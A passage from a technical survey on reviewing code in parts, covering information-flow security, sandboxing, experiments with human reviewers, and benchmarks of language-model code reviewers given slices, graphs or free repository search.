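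```
for every public input p and all secrets s1 and s2:
    output(p, s1) = output(p, s2)
```

If a program prints 7 when the secret is 3, that run alone doesn't show whether the secret affected the output. Finding out requires comparing it with a run that has a different secret. Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on the whole set of possible runs a *hyperproperty*.

Two parts of a program can expose private data together even if neither does so alone. Suppose one function publishes a shop's survey answers about whether each customer is a member. To protect the customers, it tosses a coin for each answer and reverses the answer if the coin lands heads, so each published answer is equally likely to be yes or no, whatever the truth is. Another function, which never touches the customers' data, writes the coin tosses to a public debugging page. Anyone who reads both the published answers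 and the debugging page can undo the reversals and recover every original answer.

A reviewer who read either function alone would find no leak. The survey function is safe only if no other code in the program publishes the coin tosses, including code that neither calls the survey function nor is called by it.

Comparing a unit with its description can fail for a similar reason. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, chosen unpredictably. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system is secure under their policy. A version that always outputs the secret bit does nothing the description forbids, but it reveals the secret.

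Whether parts that each keep a secret still keep it when combined depends on how secrecy is defined. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld studied a definition that several practical tools enforce. It lets a secret affect whether a program makes progress, so it allows a program that prints a public line only if a secret number is even. An observer who sees no line might be seeing a delay. But if another program keeps printing lines alongside it, the observer can see that output is continuing and that the first program's line is missing. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld proved that two programs that satisfy this definition can be insecure together. They also proved that a stricter definition, which forbids secrets from affecting progress, still holds when programs that satisfy it are combined.

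Whether noninterference carries over from the parts to the whole system also depends on how the parts are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved that it does if there is no feedback, meaning that no part's output ever gets back to that part. They also gave a way to combine parts safely when there is feedback. *Hypercontracts* (2021) extends contracts to rules like noninterference, so the work can still be divided in principle. But the contracts have to cover what information each part may reveal, which a range of allowed values, such as 0 to 1, does not.

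### Limiting what an unread part can do

A team can also restrict a part so that it can't do certain kinds of harm, even if nobody has read it. For example, `invoice()` could check the discount before using it.

```python
r = rate(customer)
if not 0 <= r <= 1:
    raise ValueError("discount out of range")
return t * (1 - r)
```

Now the formula never produces a negative bill, whatever number `rate()` returns. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) studies properties that a program satisfies *robustly*, meaning that they hold whatever other code the program is linked with. Robustness is difficult to achieve in ordinary Python because `rate()` could open a network connection before it returns, or change the prices in the order if it can find the order.

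Types can rule out some of this behaviour. If `rate()` receives only a yes-or-no membership value, and the language prevents it from reaching other data, it can't read the card number. In Haskell, a function's type also shows whether it may perform input or output, but the language has ways to bypass this, and a reviewer would need to search for them.

A *sandbox* works in more languages. It runs code in a restricted environment, here perhaps a separate process that receives a membership value, returns a number, and has no access to files or the network. The reviewer can then read a short list of permissions and the code that enforces them, instead of thousands of lines of discount rules. Sandboxing also helps with secrecy. Reviewers can't establish noninterference from a single run, but a part that never receives a secret, directly or through other parts, can't leak it.

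Unread code can still be wrong within these limits. The discount function could give everyone 100 percent off, which is in the permitted range. A sandbox around the finished program also doesn't restrict a build script that runs earlier with full access to the developer's machine, so the build needs its own restrictions.

Permissions help least with the parts that need the most access. A payment function has to read card numbers and use the network. A team can restrict the function's network access to the bank's address, but still has to trust it to charge the right amount to the right card. Reviewers would do well to read such functions closely and use sandboxes to save time on the rest.

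## Controlled experiments with human reviewers

Slices, untangled changes and call graphs all alter what a reviewer sees. Researchers run controlled experiments to learn whether this helps people find more faults. They take code with known faults, or plant some, and randomly assign reviewers to different versions of the task. If one group finds far more faults than another, the version is probably the reason, because the groups were chosen at random.

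### Reading slices instead of whole files

*On the effects of program slicing for vulnerability detection during code inspection* (Papotti, Tuma and Massacci, 2025) reports an experiment with 236 master's students on security courses from 2017 to 2023. The students looked for vulnerable lines in Java files from Apache Tomcat, a widely used web server. Some read the original file and others read only a slice of it. The vulnerabilities were of four common types, including injection and broken access control, where a program lets people do things they aren't permitted to do.

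The researchers scored the students' answers twice, once counting only exact matches and once counting any line within three lines of a vulnerable one. They included the looser score because a student who marks line 122 when the flaw is on line 120 has probably seen the problem. Three is the number of unchanged lines that the version-control program Git normally shows on each side of an edit.

Under both scores, students with slices were more likely to find at least some vulnerable lines. Among the students who found something, the two groups found equivalent numbers of exact lines, but those with slices found more with the three-line allowance. (An earlier summary of the experiment, *On the Effects of Program Slicing for Vulnerability Detection during Code Inspection* (2024), reported only the equivalence.) Slices therefore seem to help readers find the right area, but they don't clearly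 help them pick out the exact line once they are there.

The equivalence may also hide some of the benefit of slices, because it covers only students who found something, and slices changed which students did. In an invented example, 100 students read a file with four vulnerable lines, and 50 of them find three lines each. Another 100 read a slice of the file. The 50 strongest find 3.5 lines on average, and 20 weaker students, who would have found nothing in the full file, average 1.75. Students who find something average three lines in both groups, but the slice group finds 210 lines in total and the full-file group finds 150.

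However, the experiment gave slicing ideal conditions. Papotti and colleagues started the slicer from lines they knew were the right ones, and a reviewer who knew those lines would hardly need the slice. A real tool has to start from a guess, such as JoanAudit's list of risky operations, and a bad guess produces a slice that omits the flaw. Each slice also stayed within a single method, so it could not have revealed a fault in how two functions interact.

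Debugging is a fairer use of slices in one respect, because the failure provides the starting point. Bañados Schwerter, Garcia and colleagues (2025) studied this with 30 people who had worked in the software industry and knew TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with optional type declarations. Each person got six short programs that stopped with a type error, for example because a function produced a list of text instead of a list of numbers. The line that fails in such a program can be far from the line that needs fixing.

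For three of the six programs, chosen at random for each person, the editor blurred all the code that a dynamic slice had ruled out. Participants could remove the blur with a button. They highlighted the lines they would change and described a fix. The researchers had prepared the slices in advance, and the editor displayed them when someone clicked "Run", so the experiment did not involve a working slicer.

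About 30 percent of the participants relied on the slice alone to understand the bug and recommend a change, and only 11 percent turned the slice off quickly. On many tasks, people switched back and forth between the slice and the whole program. Participants gave the tool an average of 75 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. These results describe how people used slices but don't establish that slices led to better diagnoses. The switching suggests that a review tool should hide irrelevant code in a way the reviewer can undo, especially since the slice may be wrong.

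### Splitting a mixed change

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* tested whether people review a mixed change better after someone has split it by purpose. Marco di Biase and colleagues recruited 28 professional developers, doctoral students and master's students. The program was a Java version of an arcade game of about 3,000 lines. To learn the code, each participant first added three small features.

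The participants then reviewed about 100 changed lines in seven files. The changes gave an enemy in the game new behaviour and refactored the code by moving a method from each enemy's class into a class they all shared. Half of the participants got the new behaviour and the refactoring in one pull request, and the other half got a separate pull request for each. The researchers had planted three faults, so each group of 14 had 42 chances to find one.

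| | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 20 of 42 | 17 of 42 | 0.6 |
| Wrongly reported faults | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect. Only the drop in wrong reports is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

The groups in the first row were too small to show whether splitting helps reviewers find faults, though people sometimes cite that row as evidence that it doesn't. Participants found an average of 1.43 faults each in the mixed change and 1.21 in the split one. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of splitting, from about 0.8 fewer faults per person to about 0.4 more. The data are therefore compatible with splitting raising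 detection by a quarter or cutting it in half.

The result for wrong reports is also less solid than it looks. The published figures imply that six reviewers of the mixed change made one wrong report each, compared with one reviewer of the split change. The researchers also ran several tests without correcting for their number, which raises the chance of a significant result by luck. Still, the mistakes were plausible. One reviewer of the mixed change objected that only a single class used a certain method, when other classes used it too. Reviewers of the split change looked up more surrounding code, which may be why they made fewer such claims, but they did not understand the reasons for the change any better.

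Di Biase and colleagues set out to replicate an earlier result by Tao and Kim. In that earlier study, students did better on review tasks with untangled changes than with mixed ones, and took about the same time.

### Size, order and position

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli asked 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, to review one small and two larger changes to an open-source program. The researchers had added faults to all three changes. The participants worked in a web browser and took a median of 84 minutes.

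Reviewers found a significantly larger share of the faults in the small change. This supports the common advice to keep changes small, which had rested mostly on interviews and records of real projects. But the small change was not a piece of a larger one. Splitting a difficult 1,000-line change into ten pieces may not make each piece as easy to review as a change that was small to begin with, because the pieces still depend on one another.

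The same experiment tested the order in which reviewers see the parts of a change. Baum and colleagues theorised that a good order keeps related parts together and gives reviewers information before they need it. If parts A and B are related and C is not, the theory favours A, B, C over A, C, B, where the reviewer has to keep A in mind while reading C. Callee-first reading follows a similar idea.

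The results tended to support the theory but were not statistically significant, and the researchers recruited fewer people than their own calculations required. They also cite an experiment by Geffen and Maoz on the order of methods within a class. Readers tended to understand code faster when methods that call each other were close together, but that result wasn't significant either. The case for any particular reading order is therefore still based on argument rather than experimental evidence.

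There is better evidence that reviewers pay less attention to what comes later in a review. Fregnan, Bacchelli and colleagues studied the position of files, and Bacchelli (2022) describes an analysis of comments on about 200,000 pull requests from some 140 popular GitHub projects. The Shape of Code, a blog about software engineering data, presents a model fitted to comments on pull requests with fewer than ten files, in which the number of comments falls by 16 percent with each successive file. The fifth file would then get about half as many comments as the first (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50), and the ninth about a quarter as many.

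These are records of ordinary work, so position may not be the only cause. Reviewers who object to something in the first file may not repeat the objection in the fourth, and the later files may contain less to object to. The model explained only 36 percent of the variation in the number of comments, and most comments, as Bacchelli and Bird found at Microsoft, don't concern defects.

In the same talk, Bacchelli describes an experiment that avoids these problems by randomly assigning participants to see either the production code (the code that users run) or its tests first. Those who started with the tests were 250 percent more likely to find the fault in the tests and just as likely to find the faults in the production code.

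This matters for batches of 20 units, since reviewers may only glance at the last few. A team that assigns two reviewers to each batch could give them the units in opposite orders. This adds no work, but it conflicts with any scheme in which everyone reads callees first.

### What reviewers are looking for

The largest effect in any of these experiments came from changing the instructions. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people review a Java change online. Most had at least three years of professional experience, and 65 percent reviewed code every day. The change contained two planted vulnerabilities: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an outdated encryption method that attackers can break.

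The researchers told all participants that the code compiled and passed its tests. One group got no further guidance. The researchers told a second group that they were interested in security issues and gave it a definition of a vulnerability. A third group also got a security checklist based on one from OWASP, an organization that publishes guidance on web security. The last group got a shorter checklist that the researchers tailored to this change and its two vulnerabilities.

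People who had been asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect the vulnerabilities as people with no special instructions. Neither checklist improved on that significantly, not even the tailored one, which pointed almost directly at the flaws. Most of the reviewers who missed the vulnerabilities therefore probably knew enough to recognize them but were thinking about something else. Braz and colleagues cite similar evidence from an earlier experiment of their own, in which many developers who had missed a well-known vulnerability found it when they looked again after learning that the code contained one.

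Checklists may still help with ordinary faults. Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, tested whether explicit strategies help reviewers by reducing the load on working memory. According to the magazine Horizons, Gonçalves's study of 70 people showed that checklists can make the search for errors more efficient. Efficiency usually means faults found per hour, so a checklist could improve it without helping reviewers find faults they would otherwise miss.

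The lesson for a team dividing up a codebase is to give each reviewer a question along with the code. Asking "Could this file leak customer data?" sets a different task from "Review this file" and takes almost no extra effort. It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Participants in an experiment who read that the researchers care about security will expect to find something, but an employee who has read the same reminder in every pull request for a year may stop noticing it.

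Both vulnerabilities in Braz's study were also visible within the change itself. A reviewer who is thinking about security can recognize a weak encryption method from its name. But the same reviewer would miss the card-number leak in the taint-analysis example if they read only one of its three functions.

### Maps and overviews

Some newer studies test tools that show reviewers the whole codebase or change and let them move down to the details. Gao and colleagues built one called CodeMap after interviewing code auditors. The auditors already used ChatGPT to explain individual functions, but they complained that it explained poorly how several files fit together and that they had to break up the project for it by hand. CodeMap uses a language model to draw an interactive map of a codebase, and the user can switch between the overall structure and single functions.

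Nine experienced developers and six novices tried the tool. The experienced developers found it more intuitive and easier to use than a conventional tool that draws a fixed diagram. They relied 79 percent less on reading a model's written answers and spent 90 percent more time using the map. The novices felt they understood the code better and did less aimless clicking.

Nobody counted faults in this study, and Spinellis warned that reviewers can easily overestimate how well they understand code. A clear map could lead them to overestimate it more, especially if the model that drew the map missed some of the calls.

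Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, studied changes that language models write across several files. Working with JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, they held workshops with 17 practitioners who had reviewed such changes. The participants listed 64 difficulties, sorted them into groups and voted on how serious each group was. Of the 17 votes for "dangerous", 12 went to problems of trust. A model presents risky and routine code with the same confidence, so reviewers can't tell where to concentrate.

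Seven of the participants returned to help design a better process. In the new process, a reviewer first reads an overview of the change, then an analysis of each file, and then snippets of code. The tool rates the risk of each file and line and can guide the reviewer through the change step by step.

The researchers showed an animation of this design in an online survey. They received 97 responses and discarded 54 that appeared to come from language models. Of the remaining 43 respondents, 63 percent expected the design to reduce their reviewing effort, and 52 percent expected to spend less effort deciding what to trust. Average ratings for the three levels were between 3.5 and 3.9 out of 5. These are mildly positive opinions about a tool that nobody had used. In addition, 35 percent of the respondents had attended one of the workshops, so some were rating their own ideas.

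Risk ratings could also hide the faults that are hardest to find. If the tool rates each line by how it looks on its own, it will steer reviewers away from both lines that cause the discount fault.

### Faults that need several parts of the code

Researchers have planted *delocalized* defects, which a reader can hardly find without combining information from several parts of a program. Some of the faults in the experiment by Baum and colleagues were of this kind.

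Baum and colleagues expected that finding such defects would depend on working memory, the short-term store that people use while they process information. Psychologists measure its capacity by having people memorize items and do another task in between. Among the 45 of 50 participants who had scores, those with a higher capacity found more of the delocalized defects, though the association was only moderate and other factors influenced it. There was almost no association for other defects.

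This result is some of the best evidence that faults spanning several parts are difficult in a different way from ordinary faults. To find them, a reviewer has to keep one piece of code in mind while reading another, and people vary in how much they can keep. The result doesn't prove that memory is the cause, because experimenters can't assign working memory at random, and people with a high capacity may differ in other ways. If memory is the cause, written contracts should help, because a reviewer can look up what `rate()` returns instead of remembering it.

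A series of experiments by Dunsmore and colleagues, which Baum and colleagues summarize, came close to testing this. Starting in 2000, they developed a reading technique for delocalized defects in which reviewers write an abstract description of each piece of code. The technique did not significantly change the share of faults that reviewers found, but Abdelnabi and colleagues later measured faults found per hour and saw an improvement.

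### Does dividing code help people find faults?

Two of these experiments compared divided code with undivided code. Slices helped more students find at least one fault, while splitting a mixed change had no clear effect on the number of faults found. The second experiment may have been too small to show an effect. The results may also differ because a slice gives reviewers fewer lines to search, whereas the two pull requests together contained the same 100 lines as the single one. Reviewers of Baum's small change also had less to read, and their high detection rate fits this explanation.

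If that is right, much of the benefit disappears when a team has to review everything. The students with slices could ignore the rest of the file because the researchers knew that the vulnerable lines were in the slice. In a complete review, somebody has to read the lines that the slice leaves out. Each reviewer might still do better with less code to read, but the experiment tested only the slice with the flaw in it, not how much a team finds or how long it takes when it reviews all the code in slices.

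The evidence that dividing code saves effort is even weaker. Tao and Kim's students did not finish faster with untangled changes. Abdelnabi's reviewers found more faults per hour, but they used a different way of reading, not smaller pieces of code. The 63 percent in the JetBrains survey were making a prediction. Anyone who divides code mainly to save reviewers' time is relying on common sense, which may be correct, but these experiments don't confirm it.

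The greatest risk of dividing code is that reviewers who see the parts separately will miss a fault that is visible only in combination. None of the experiments compared such reviewers with reviewers who saw the parts together. Baum and colleagues planted faults that reviewers could find only by looking at several parts, but every reviewer had the whole change available. Papotti and colleagues showed reviewers only slices of code, but each slice came from a single method. None of the experiments included malicious behaviour deliberately spread over several units, either. How much people miss when they review code in parts is therefore unknown.

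The missing experiment would be simple. Pairs of reviewers could check programs like the billing example under three arrangements. In some pairs, both people would see all the files. In others, one person would get `discounts.py` and the other `billing.py`. The remaining pairs would divide the files the same way and also get a contract for each function. The researchers would count a fault as found if either member of the pair reported it.

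It would need many people, though. Suppose the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between pairs that find the fault 40 percent of the time and pairs that find it 60 percent of the time. A standard formula gives the number of pairs needed for each arrangement.

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4] / (0.6 − 0.4)²
  = 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04
  ≈ 94.1, so 95 pairs
```

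The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the 80 percent chance of detection. Three arrangements with 95 pairs each would require 570 reviewers, more than twice as many as the slicing experiment gathered in seven years. Researchers would need fewer if each pair reviewed several programs, but people who had caught one fault between two files would probably start looking for others like it.

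## Tests of model reviewers given slices, graphs or whole repositories

A language model can review the same change many times with different context, because it retains no memory of earlier attempts. Researchers can therefore keep the model and the code fixed and vary only the context. The same experiment with human reviewers would take hundreds of people.

People who use a model to review code have to choose which code to show it, because a large codebase may not fit into one prompt and several of the tests below suggest that irrelevant code makes a review worse.

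### Three ways to choose the context

The simplest way to give a model reviewer context is a *fixed slice*. A conventional tool starts from the changed lines, applies a rule such as "add the whole function around them", and puts the result in the prompt. The model reviews only that code and can't retrieve more.

The second way uses a *graph*. A tool first builds a call graph or dependence graph of the code. The model, or a program that reads the model's answers, then queries the graph for items such as every caller of `rate()`, and the code returned goes into the next prompt.

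The third way is *free search*. The model works as an agent in a copy of the repository, where it can search for text, open files and sometimes run the program. It chooses what to look at next and when to stop.

Consider the pull request that changes `rate()` from 0.20 to 20. The reviewer needs to see `invoice()`, which is in another file.

| Source of context | What decides what the model sees | When the model sees `invoice()` |
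|---|---|---|
| Fixed slice | A rule set before the review | If the rule includes callers |
| Graph | The queries and the arrows in the graph | If something asks for callers and the arrow exists |
| Free search | The model's own choices | If it searches for uses of `rate` |

The first two methods miss whatever their graphs leave out. Free search can fill some of these gaps. If the program keeps its discount functions in a table, a text search for `member_rate` finds the table even when the call graph has no arrow. The search finds nothing if the program builds the function's name from pieces of text, but running the program would still expose the wrong bill if the model tries a customer who is a member. Code from an unknown author should run only in a sandbox.

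### Kuaishou's fixed slices

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, built a reviewer that uses fixed slices. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of slice for C++ code.

- *Original Diff* contains the changed lines and little else.
- *Parent Function* contains the smallest function around the changed lines.
- *Left Flow* takes the variables that the changed lines affect and traces them back to the code that set them. The name refers to the left side of an assignment.
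- *Full Flow* also traces the values that the changed lines read, and adds the signatures of the functions they call.

A signature gives a function's name, inputs and return type, but not its code. If someone edited the formula in `invoice()`, Full Flow would show the model that `rate()` takes a customer and returns a number, but not that the number is 20. The descriptions of the four slices don't mention callers, so if someone changed `rate()`, the slices would probably not include `invoice()`.

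The system then passes the slices through several roles, each of which is a language model with its own instructions.

1. Three reviewers comment on each slice. They score every comment from 1 to 7 on whether it is more than a nitpick, whether the problem is real and how serious it is. The system drops comments that score 4 or less on either of the first two questions and keeps the most serious of the rest, usually five.
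2. A meta-reviewer merges the comments that several reviewers made and drops those that only one made.
3. A validator goes back to the code, scores the remaining comments again and drops the weak ones.
4. A translator puts the final comments into the developers' language.

No role in this description reads the entire change at once, so a fault that lies between two slices could escape all of them.

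Lu and colleagues tested the system on 45 past changes that had each caused a fault and cost the company money. The average change touched eight C++ files and added 417 lines. They counted the faults that the system's comments identified. These are the results with the largest model they used, Llama 3.1 405B. The first column of results is an average of three runs.

| Slice | One reviewer, all comments | Three reviewers, merged | After the validator |
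|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diff | 10.7 of 45 | 6 | 5 |
| Parent Function | 14.3 | 9 | 5 |
| Left Flow | 16.7 | 14 | 9 |
| Full Flow | 17.7 | 14 | 9 |

The paper's main result is a twofold improvement over standard uses of language models. The table shows that much of the difference came from the slices. With the same model and roles, the system found 14 faults using Left Flow and 6 using only the changed lines. Full Flow supplied more code but had no advantage over Left Flow once the system merged the comments. Lu and colleagues suggest that the longer input distracted the model.

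The best slice also depended on the type of fault. After validation, Left Flow found 8 of the 31 security faults, a category that included errors such as reading past the end of an array, but only 1 of the 12 logic faults. Parent Function found 1 security fault and 4 logic faults. No slice found either of the two performance faults. Tracing variables presumably helps reveal errors in what a variable can hold, while an unbroken function makes it easier to see what the code is meant to do.

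By these counts, running both slices would have found between 12 and 14 faults, depending on how many the two had in common, compared with 9 for Left Flow alone. It would also have produced more comments to check.

Even after validation, about three quarters of the comments with Left Flow were false alarms, meaning they had nothing to do with the known fault. This measure is harsh because it includes useful remarks about other problems. Five experienced developers needed about six minutes to check the comments on each change.

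Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since three runs with Original Diff and identical settings found between 8 and 13 faults before filtering. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so the totals don't show how well current models would do. The comparison between slices is more likely to hold for newer models, although extra code may distract them less.

### A model that writes the queries

Lekssays and colleagues use a model to select what to extract. Their system, LLMxCPG, starts from a *code property graph*, which combines the code's grammatical structure, the order in which statements can run, and the dependences between them.

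1. One model reads the code and writes a query for the graph. The query might ask for every path from a length supplied by a user to a function that copies data into a buffer.
2. Joern, a static analysis tool, runs the query and returns the paths.
3. The system adds the variables that appear on the same lines, then computes a backward slice from them and the paths.
4. A second model reads the slice and answers "vulnerable" or "safe".

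This can find risky functions that a fixed list would leave out. The researchers compared it on 50 samples with Joern's own scanner, which runs a standard set of queries. The scanner found none of the vulnerable samples.

The drawback is that a bad query removes the evidence before the second model sees it. General-purpose models could hardly write the query language, and only 132 of DeepSeek-V3's 1,278 queries were valid. The researchers then trained a smaller model for the job, and all 1,278 of its queries were valid. Even a valid query can look for the wrong thing, however. Three security experts read the queries from 25 cases that the system had judged wrongly. In 40 percent of these cases, the query looked for a different kind of flaw, and in another 32 percent it missed necessary context.

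The slices were 68 to 91 percent smaller than the original code, depending on the collection. The system was 81 percent accurate on new examples from one collection it had trained on and 72.5 percent accurate on those from another. On collections it had not trained on, its accuracy was much closer to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

| Unseen collection | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
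| SVEN, single functions | 60.2% | 55.9% | 95.3% |
| ReposVul, code from whole projects | 63.4% | 54.2% | 70.0% |
| Flaws published in 2025 | 60.0% | 59.2% | 64.4% |

(The ReposVul figures don't fit together. With equal numbers of vulnerable and safe samples, that precision and recall would give an accuracy of about 55 percent.)

The last row is the best guide to new code, though it covers only 57 flaws, each paired with its corrected version. Judging by its figures, the system also flagged about 44 percent of the corrected versions. At these rates, if a codebase produced 1,000 slices, 10 of them vulnerable, the system would flag about 6 of the vulnerable slices and 440 of the safe ones. The false-alarm rate could be lower in practice, because ordinary safe code may be easier to recognize as safe than a recently corrected flaw, but it would have to be much lower to save a reviewer any time.

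Edits that didn't alter what a program does could also change the verdicts. When the researchers moved the code of each function into a separate function, recall on one collection rose from 45 to 67.5 percent and precision fell from 100 to 67.5 percent. A system that tracked only the flow of data would have given the same answers before and after the move.

LLMxCPG can't start from a whole codebase either, because its first model has to read the code before it can write a query, so a person or another tool has to choose the files. That model could take in about 32,000 tokens, and the researchers had to leave out 24 otherwise suitable flaws from 2025 because the files were too long.

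### Following a value from function to function

*RepoAudit* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reads one function at a time and uses the call graph to choose the next. The tool looks for three kinds of memory fault, including null-pointer errors.

1. A simple pattern matcher lists the starting points, such as every line that sets a pointer to null.
2. The model reads the function around a starting point and reports where the null value can go on each path through it.
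3. If the value leaves the function, the program looks up the caller or the called function in the call graph and gives that to the model. It stores each answer so that it doesn't have to ask again.
4. If the null value reaches a line that uses the pointer, the program joins the steps into one path. It checks that the statements can run in that order and asks the model whether any conditions along the path contradict each other.

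The model never has to keep a long path in view, because the program stores the intermediate results.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RepoAudit reported 51 faults in 15 projects that averaged 251,000 lines. Forty were real, a precision of 78 percent, and 21 of those 40 spanned more than one function. Checking a project took 26 minutes and cost $2.54 on average. With three later models, also now old, precision rose to between 82 and 88 percent.

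The cost depended more on the number of starting points than on the size of the code. Checking the 1.4 million lines of the Linux sound drivers for memory leaks took one prompt and cost $0.03. Checking a 220,000-line part of a text-handling library for uses of memory that the program had already released took 662 prompts and cost $18.15.

RepoAudit found all 21 faults that earlier researchers had reported in these projects, but its recall on other faults is unknown. It follows a path through at most four functions. That limit probably covers most of the relevant paths, since flaws that crossed functions involved an average of 2.8 functions in an earlier count. However, an attacker who knew the limit could evade it by spreading a flaw across five functions.

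The method works for faults with a recognizable start and end, such as null pointers. The discount fault doesn't fit because the number 20 isn't dangerous in itself. To search for it this way, someone would first have to state that `invoice()` needs a discount between 0 and 1.

### Free search and faults in other files

Two benchmarks from 2026 separate the problems a reviewer can see in the diff from those that require reading code outside it. For *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 200 pull requests in ten programming languages, with 1,505 problems that software engineers had confirmed. The engineers also recorded how much context each problem required.

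| Context needed | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The changed block | 754 | 50% |
| The rest of the file | 518 | 34% |
| Other files or information about the pull request | 233 | 15% |

Five models reviewed the pull requests with several kinds of context. In one setup, the model got only the diff, title and description. In another, a search program added the three pieces of code whose text was most similar to the change. In a third, the model ran as an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, and chose what to read. The table gives the results for the two commercial models.

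| Model | Context | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Diff only | 42.9% | 8.7% |
| | Similar code added | 42.9% | 8.0% |
| | Free search | 10.1% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Diff only | 47.1% | 7.0% |
| | Similar code added | 47.2% | 6.7% |
| | Free search | 3.0% | 9.9% |

(The published results for a fourth arrangement, which selected code by shared words, appear to be listed against the wrong models.)

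Adding similar code made almost no difference. One likely reason is that the code most similar to a function often isn't the code it depends on. The code most like `invoice()` may be another function that calculates a bill, which doesn't show what `rate()` returns. Similar code could also have helped slightly on the 15 percent of problems that needed other files, without noticeably changing overall recall.

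When it could search freely, Claude 4.5 Sonnet made far fewer comments, and a much larger share of them were right, but it missed nine tenths of the problems. Zhang and colleagues think that an agent can concentrate on the code it has chosen to look up and overlook the rest. A team that wants a few reliable warnings might prefer this kind of review, but it is weak evidence that a change has no other faults. GPT-5.2 did worse both at making correct comments and at finding problems, perhaps partly because it was working inside another company's program. Stronger agents have appeared since, and we can learn little about them from this benchmark.

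GPT-5.2's recall of 47.1 percent with only the diff is surprisingly high. If the model had found only the problems visible in the changed block, it would have needed to find 94 percent of them. More likely, it also guessed at some problems that it couldn't confirm.

The list of problems is also biased toward faults that models can find. Six language models, including all five tested models, proposed 1,114 of the 1,505 problems, which engineers then checked. The rest came from the original human reviews. A fault that none of the six models noticed is on the list only if a human reviewer mentioned it, so the benchmark probably overstates the tested models' recall.

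None of these results shows what a reviewer gains from running the code. The agent setup changed several things at once, including how the model searched, how many comments it made and which program controlled it.

### Does more context always help?

The other benchmark gives the clearest evidence that more context doesn't help. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether eight models could find the problems that human reviewers had raised in 350 pull requests. With the diff and a short summary, the models found between 15 and 31 percent of those problems. All eight did worse when Kumar added information about the surrounding code, and worse again when he added the signatures of tests. The largest drop was on problems that required understanding unchanged code in the same file, where the added material should have helped most.

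Kumar's explanation is that long inputs dilute a model's attention, but his prompts contained only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, which is short even for 2024 models. The average pull request added 218 lines and removed 63, enough to fill most or all of that space, so some prompts may have left out part of the diff. The study also gives two conflicting figures for the share of its problems that are visible in the diff, 34 percent and 66 percent. Its results are therefore good evidence that extra text can hurt performance in a short prompt, but weak evidence about models that can read whole files.

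Other comparisons suggest that the choice and presentation of the code matter more than its length. Guo and colleagues prompted a model directly with the functions involved in the 40 faults that RepoAudit had found. The model found 1 fault when given single functions and 10 when given the related functions together. RepoAudit had found all 40 by going through functions one at a time and recording each result. The test favours RepoAudit because it leaves out any fault that RepoAudit missed and direct prompting might have caught.

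LLMxCPG's second model also did better with less code. When Lekssays and colleagues gave it the full code instead of slices, its accuracy fell from 60 to 51 percent on SVEN and from 72.5 to 49 percent on one of the collections it had trained on. Part of this drop may be due to the unfamiliar input rather than distraction, because the researchers had trained the model on slices.

At Kuaishou, on the other hand, including traced variables helped, and the changed lines alone gave the worst results. Code that affects the change seems worth including even when it makes the prompt longer, but code that only resembles the change or is near it may not be.

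It is hard to be more exact by comparing scores across studies. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) covers 99 papers and describes their datasets as scattered and widely different in design, so a model that finds a third of the faults in one benchmark and 47 percent in another has not necessarily improved.

### Does a second model provide an independent check?

Suppose two model reviewers each miss a fraction m of the faults, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers always miss the same faults.

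```
share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)
```

If two reviewers each find a third of the faults (m = 2/3) and their misses are unrelated, together they find 56 percent. They find 44 percent if ρ is 0.5, and 33 percent if ρ is 1, because the second reviewer then finds only the faults the first one found.

Model reviewers can realistically be expected to find about a third of faults. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 174 pull requests, each with one known fault, and the two best systems found 33 and 34 percent of the faults. These should have been relatively easy to find, because the researchers had used a model to remove faults that seemed to need outside context. However, that model read the later fix, which can make a fault look more obvious than it was in the original change.

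The Kuaishou tests show the effect of having a second model check the first one's comments. These results are for Left Flow, with two sizes of Llama 3.1.

| Reviewer | Validator | Faults found | Unrelated comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | None | 9 of 45 | 84% |
| 70B | 70B | 1 | 37% |
| 70B | 405B | 8 | 56% |
| 405B | None | 14 | 88% |
| 405B | 70B | 1 | 39% |
| 405B | 405B | 9 | 75% |

As a validator, the smaller model rejected nearly every correct comment, whichever model had written it. The larger model kept most of the correct comments and still removed many false alarms. Using the smaller model as the reviewer and the larger one as the validator therefore worked much better than the reverse.

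The last column makes the smaller validator look better than it was. In a similar test with Full Flow, the 70B model filled every role and found none of the faults, so all of its comments were by definition unrelated to them. Its published false-alarm rate was still 47 percent, apparently because changes with no comments counted as having no false alarms. A validator can therefore lower its rate by deleting all the comments on a change.

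Checking comments doesn't always lose faults, though. Mistral Large, another model in the study, kept every fault it had found when it validated its own comments. When Pereira and colleagues had four models criticize and revise their own reviews, all four found a larger share of the known faults. The gain was small for the strongest, GPT-5.2, and could have been due to chance. The results probably differ from those of Kuaishou's system because a model revising its review can add comments, while a validator only judges the ones it receives.

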